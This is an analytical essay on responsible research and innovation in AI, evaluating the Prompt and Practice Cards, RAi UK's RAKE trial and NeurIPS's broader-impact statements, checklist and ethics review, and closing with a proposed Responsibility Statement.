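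Portillo and colleagues had run twelve sessions with the first version of the cards, averaging 14 people each. First-year PhD students said the cards helped them think of things they had not considered. Other users found some cards too obvious ("Training", "Open Science") or irrelevant ("Science Education"), and thought the title "Hard to reach" inappropriate. Most sessions had a facilitator who already knew the cards, so the deck had not removed the need for expertise that Stahl and colleagues identified. The designers hoped extra instruction cards would make the deck easier to use alone.

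Portillo (2024) reports in *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards* that by October 2024 the team had handed out more than 300 decks in five countries and used the cards at more than 50 events. The BBC had used them to develop its own toolkit. All 61 people who had answered a survey by then were positive about the cards. These figures don't measure whether the cards change anyone's research. Portillo says that sessions with the cards changed the direction of some UKRI-funded projects, but doesn't describe the changes.

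### From the TAS Hub to RAi UK

RAi UK has put much of the meso-level argument into practice. According to Stahl and colleagues, it pays for a programme lead and a coordinator for responsible innovation, runs workshops, and asks every project to name somebody responsible for RRI. They say their study partly inspired these arrangements. RAi UK has also adopted the cards across its programme, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Responsible Research & Innovation*.

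Some researchers may be using the cards more to win funding than to change their research. Portillo reports that representatives of all of RAi UK's "Keystone" projects had used them when preparing their proposals. One academic in the survey had recommended the cards to former colleagues for the RRI part of their grant applications. One of Stahl's interviewees described writing these sections as "funding driven". Chen and colleagues found that a good proposal can still lead to better research, but somebody would have to check what the teams did after they got their grants.

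Webb's documented role in RAi UK is fairly small. On 4 March 2025 she and Pepita Barnard, a research fellow at Nottingham, gave a webinar on the partnership between the TAS Hub and Good Systems. RAi UK's *In Conversation with* (2025) describes the partnership as sharing research and good practice between the two centres and bringing in new members, including people outside universities and in the Global South. It lists Webb's post at Nottingham but no position in RAi UK. Good Systems' *Partners in Ethical AI* (2022) announced the partnership in August 2022, before RAi UK existed. Webb's influence on RAi UK comes at least as much through the cards and the 2024 study, both joint work with many others.

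### Trying the cards in a company

RAKE, an RAi UK project that ran from December 2023 to November 2025, tried the cards outside universities. Marina Jirotka led it, and Webb is not listed as a team member. Its main partner was Kainos, a digital services company with nearly 3,000 employees. Eight Kainos delivery managers, who run software projects for clients, used the cards in their normal work for eight weeks and filled in an anonymous report each week.

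Jirotka, Ten Holter and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Innovation Advantage in Knowledge Exchange*, present the results as quotations from these reports. One manager said the cards had helped the team "be brave" in a sensitive discussion, and another said they had led to "an outcome quicker than usual". A third would have liked more time. Some found their existing processes already fitted well with responsible innovation. This is not surprising, since senior managers at Kainos were committed to it before the project began, according to RAi UK's *RAKE*. Procter and Portillo, in *Responsible Innovation into action*, report that some managers suggested changes to make the cards fit their work better. Kainos has since worked on adding responsible innovation to the toolkit its managers use.

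In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) goes much further and says RAKE proves that "responsible innovation enhances rather than hinders commercial development". The published results don't support this. They come from eight managers at one sympathetic company, with no comparison group and no figures for cost, speed or software quality. The researchers surveyed the managers before and after the trial, but RAi UK's account of the project doesn't include the answers. Perez Vallejos and colleagues ended their 2023 editorial by saying that how to measure RRI's effect on research was an open question, and RAKE has not reported a measured effect on commercial work.

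## Can written statements make computer scientists consider the effects of their research?

RAi UK can require RRI only from the projects it funds, but a big conference can reach researchers in any country, including those at companies that never apply for public grants. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, announced that every submitted paper must include a section on its broader impact, covering possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative".

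*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) assessed the rule after its first year. Carina Prunkl, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, is the first of six authors and Webb the fourth. Webb's five co-authors all had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks, including those from advanced AI, and had helped write an unofficial guide to the new statements. The article therefore combines RRI with AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and professional norms can steer AI.

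### The rule in its first year

The organisers argued that as machine learning spread, researchers should think about harmful uses and "the consequences of failure" as well as benefits. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that a discussion was not applicable. Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, but the conference would not reject a paper for a weak statement alone.

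NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review. Reviewers could flag papers that worried them, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Thirteen of more than 9,400 full submissions reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. According to the organisers' account, quoted in the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), some authors had to discuss risks and remedies more clearly, and others had to remove a problematic dataset.

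Removing a dataset is a real change to a piece of research, but the advisers saw only about one submission in 700. They never saw papers with weak technical reviews, so their cases don't show how common such problems were.

### How the rule compares with other checks

Prunkl and colleagues compared the rule with university ethics boards, with other computing conferences that check ethics, and with research funders. They distinguished the "narrow" effects of carrying out the research, such as harm to a participant, from "broad" effects, which include what people later do with the results.

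| | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2020 | All except very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| Ethics boards | Research on people | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Other computing conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Funders | All | Broad | Mainly good | Early |

RRI calls, roughly, for a check that comes early, looks at broad effects and gives proper weight to harm. None of these checks does all three. Funders come closest, but they usually ask about "public benefit" and "societal needs", so applicants have little reason to mention harm.

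A case from another conference suggested that NeurIPS would find it difficult to judge ethics. In 2015 researchers submitted a paper on internet censorship to SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. They had tested which websites were accessible by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that ethical oversight by peers can suffer when a field has not yet agreed on its norms. Unlike SIGCOMM's committee, which was debating something that had already happened, NeurIPS authors had to write about effects that might never occur.

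### Benefits modelled on AREA

The benefits Prunkl and colleagues thought possible closely follow the AREA framework. Under "anticipation", researchers may spot applications and technical risks before anyone else because they know the limits of their own methods. This could ease the "pacing problem", the long delay between a disruptive technology and the rules that govern it. Under "action", researchers could look for ways to prevent a harm or change the direction of their work, and policymakers could respond before the harm occurred. Under "reflection and awareness", the habit of writing statements could eventually produce a generation of researchers who choose their topics with society in mind.

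AREA's remaining activity, engagement, became "coordination". The statements would show where AI researchers agree or disagree about risks, and experts in other fields could take up the issues. This is a much weaker demand than engagement, because a researcher can write a whole statement without speaking to anyone the technology might affect.

### What could go wrong, and the proposed remedies

Prunkl and colleagues wrote that success was "by no means guaranteed". They grouped their suggestions under transparency, guidance, incentives and deliberation, and most of the problems they raised correspond to one of these groups.

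| Problem | Proposed remedy | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, biased or speculative statements | Example statements for authors and clear standards for reviewers | Guidance, transparency |
| Computer scientists have no training in foreseeing social effects | Workshops, tutorials and a pool of ethics experts to consult | Guidance |
| Authors near a deadline gain little from a good statement | Prizes, citations and a role for the statements in peer review | Incentives |
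| Readers feel falsely secure because authors left out or played down risks | Outside experts among the reviewers | Incentives |
| Researchers treat ethics as an add-on | A clear explanation of what the statements are for | Transparency |
| Employers want their researchers to stress the benefits | Published data on employers' influence, and ways to reduce legal and reputational costs | Deliberation |

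The remedies for the last two problems are the least convincing. Explaining the purpose of a separate section still leaves it separate. UKRI had already scrapped a similar section in its grant applications, "Pathways to Impact", because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout the proposal. An employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep a serious risk out of a paper, and a prize for good statements would not remove that reason. Prunkl and colleagues recognise the problem but suggest only that the community investigate how to reduce the costs of disclosure to employers.

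Better evidence for guidance comes from an experiment at EPSRC, which included a section on responsible innovation in a major funding call on nanoscience for capturing and using carbon (EPSRC, 2010). Applicants to the call, which Owen and Goldberg studied, had to submit a risk register listing any potential environmental, health, societal or other impacts, and any ethical concerns. The register therefore came early, covered broad effects and concerned harm, the combination missing from the comparison above.

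Prunkl and colleagues report that very few applicants addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal impacts. Most wrote about relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance on assessing impacts and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who dealt more fully with larger impacts had involved specialists from other disciplines.

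This is good evidence that asking researchers early is not enough. Guidance might not have solved the problem, because applicants competing for a grant also had an obvious reason not to dwell on serious risks. Prunkl and colleagues warn that very prescriptive guidance could lead authors to copy out standard phrases.

### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, tested some of these predictions on the statements in all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. Carolyn Ashurst had co-written the earlier article, but Webb was not involved in this one. The average statement was 169 words long. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out. Even among theory papers, whose authors were often allowed to skip the statement, three-quarters included some attempt at one.

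The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. This fits the EPSRC finding about specialists, but most teams had no such specialist. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone outside for support.

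The statements also tended to discuss benefits more than harms. On average, they contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, partly because an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without saying so. The true imbalance may therefore be larger.

The evidence on commercial pressure is inconclusive. Papers written entirely by company researchers opted out of the statement slightly less often than purely academic ones (7% against 11%), though the 7% is only eight papers. But a company worried about its reputation would probably not have its researchers skip the statement, since writing about a minor risk would be safer. Counting words cannot detect this.

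The rule got most authors to write a statement, and a few wrote thorough ones. It is harder to tell how much it made them think, since a team with its own ethics specialists might have analysed misuse anyway. Ashurst and colleagues also think one year is too short to judge what such a rule could achieve, especially with such limited official guidance.

### Is the end of a project too late?

Under RRI, researchers reflect on their work from the start of a project. By the time they submit a conference paper, they have collected the data, trained the model and obtained the results. Prunkl and colleagues concede that any intervention at that stage is "ex post". They hope the statements will affect what happens next. Authors might choose their later projects differently, other researchers might develop safeguards, and policymakers might act before the technology is in wide use.

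This answer is fairly good as far as the technology is concerned. Many methods need further work before anyone can sell them, so a warning in the paper may still reach a company or regulator in time. The warning won't help if the researchers have already released a working model that anyone can download.

The case that statements change the research itself is weaker, because it relies on authors applying the lesson to their next project. Ashurst and colleagues found some evidence of reflection and coordination in the statements but reported none of anticipation or action, which would include a change of research direction. They could hardly have found such a change in a single year's papers, since detecting it would require following the same researchers over several projects.

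A permanent rule might also have led researchers to think about harms earlier, such as when choosing their data, because they would know they had to write about them later. NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year, so authors never had the chance to get used to it.

### From statement to checklist

In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained why they had replaced the separate section with a list of questions. Authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The questions covered reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact, including whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The chairs put the questions in the paper template, hoping that people would think about responsible practices "early on".

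The template may lead authors to reflect during the weeks of writing up instead of on the night of the deadline, but most of the experiments are finished before writing up begins. The chairs were wise to ask only about negative effects, since authors need little encouragement to describe benefits. But they also counted any discussion of harm towards the page limit, unlike in 2020. They raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but as Ashurst and colleagues point out, authors can use the extra page for something else.

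When authors can discuss harm anywhere in a paper, the discussion is less of an add-on but harder to check. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the checklist did not direct ethics reviewers to enough of the information they needed. Reviewers found it difficult to judge a paper without reading all of it, and designated sections would have made this easier.

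The 2021 review was much larger than the first. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the organisers sent these to ethics reviewers regardless of their technical quality. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight conditionally, all of which eventually appeared.

Which papers got flagged depended largely on which committee reviewed them. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. In about a quarter of cases where two ethics reviewers assessed the same paper, they disagreed on whether it had an ethical issue. Prunkl and colleagues had warned of this kind of inconsistency, and the results are the best evidence for their view that reviewers need agreed standards.

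NeurIPS has kept the checklist. In its FAQ for authors (NeurIPS (2025)) and its current handbook (NeurIPS (2026)), it says that a section on broader impacts is optional but that authors should still consider potential negative effects. NeurIPS asks them, in its checklist guidelines, to think about harms when a technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when somebody misuses it. For example, authors who improve image generators might point out that people could use them to make deepfakes, but authors who propose a general method for training neural networks don't need to mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster.

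This exemption saves authors from pointless speculation, but it also excuses some of the research with the widest possible effects. Under AREA, researchers would still have to anticipate those effects, which doesn't require predicting them.

NeurIPS rejects any paper without a checklist before review, but answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not grounds for rejection. It tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their role as advisory and reserves rejection on ethical grounds for rare, gross violations of its code of ethics. This leniency makes sense because authors who expected punishment would hide the risks they knew about, but it also gives busy authors little reason to do more than fill in the checklist.

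Publishing the checklist answers may help a little. NeurIPS includes each accepted paper's checklist in the final version. Language-processing conferences adopted a similar practice starting with EMNLP 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), which adds that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. ACL Rolling Review based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one.

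### The Responsibility Statement

In 2024 Virginia Portillo, Webb and four colleagues proposed a different kind of document, the "Responsibility Statement". According to the abstract in Horizon's *EFRESH Output*, researchers would use it to record their commitments, for their own use and to share with stakeholders or the public. The paper gives four examples, two for academic readers and two for general audiences. Between them, the examples approach responsibility through safety, safeguarding, privacy, impact and the four Ps of AREA Plus. Portillo cites the paper as an example of research that came out of team discussions using the Prompts and Practice cards.

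A commitment has an advantage over a prediction because other people can check whether the researchers kept it. For example, a team designing a care robot might promise never to record video in bedrooms and to tell the care home about every fall the robot missed. Residents' relatives could hold the team to that promise, but they could do much less with a conference paper's prediction that robots "may affect the quality of care". A team could also make its commitments at the start of a project to avoid the problem of timing, although the paper's title refers to statements on project "outputs".

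The idea grew out of the team's own practice, and the team presents the paper as the start of a wider discussion. The abstract doesn't mention a trial with other research groups, a test of whether readers find the statements useful, or a proposal to make them compulsory. If the statements stay voluntary, most of the researchers who write them may already think about the effects of their work.
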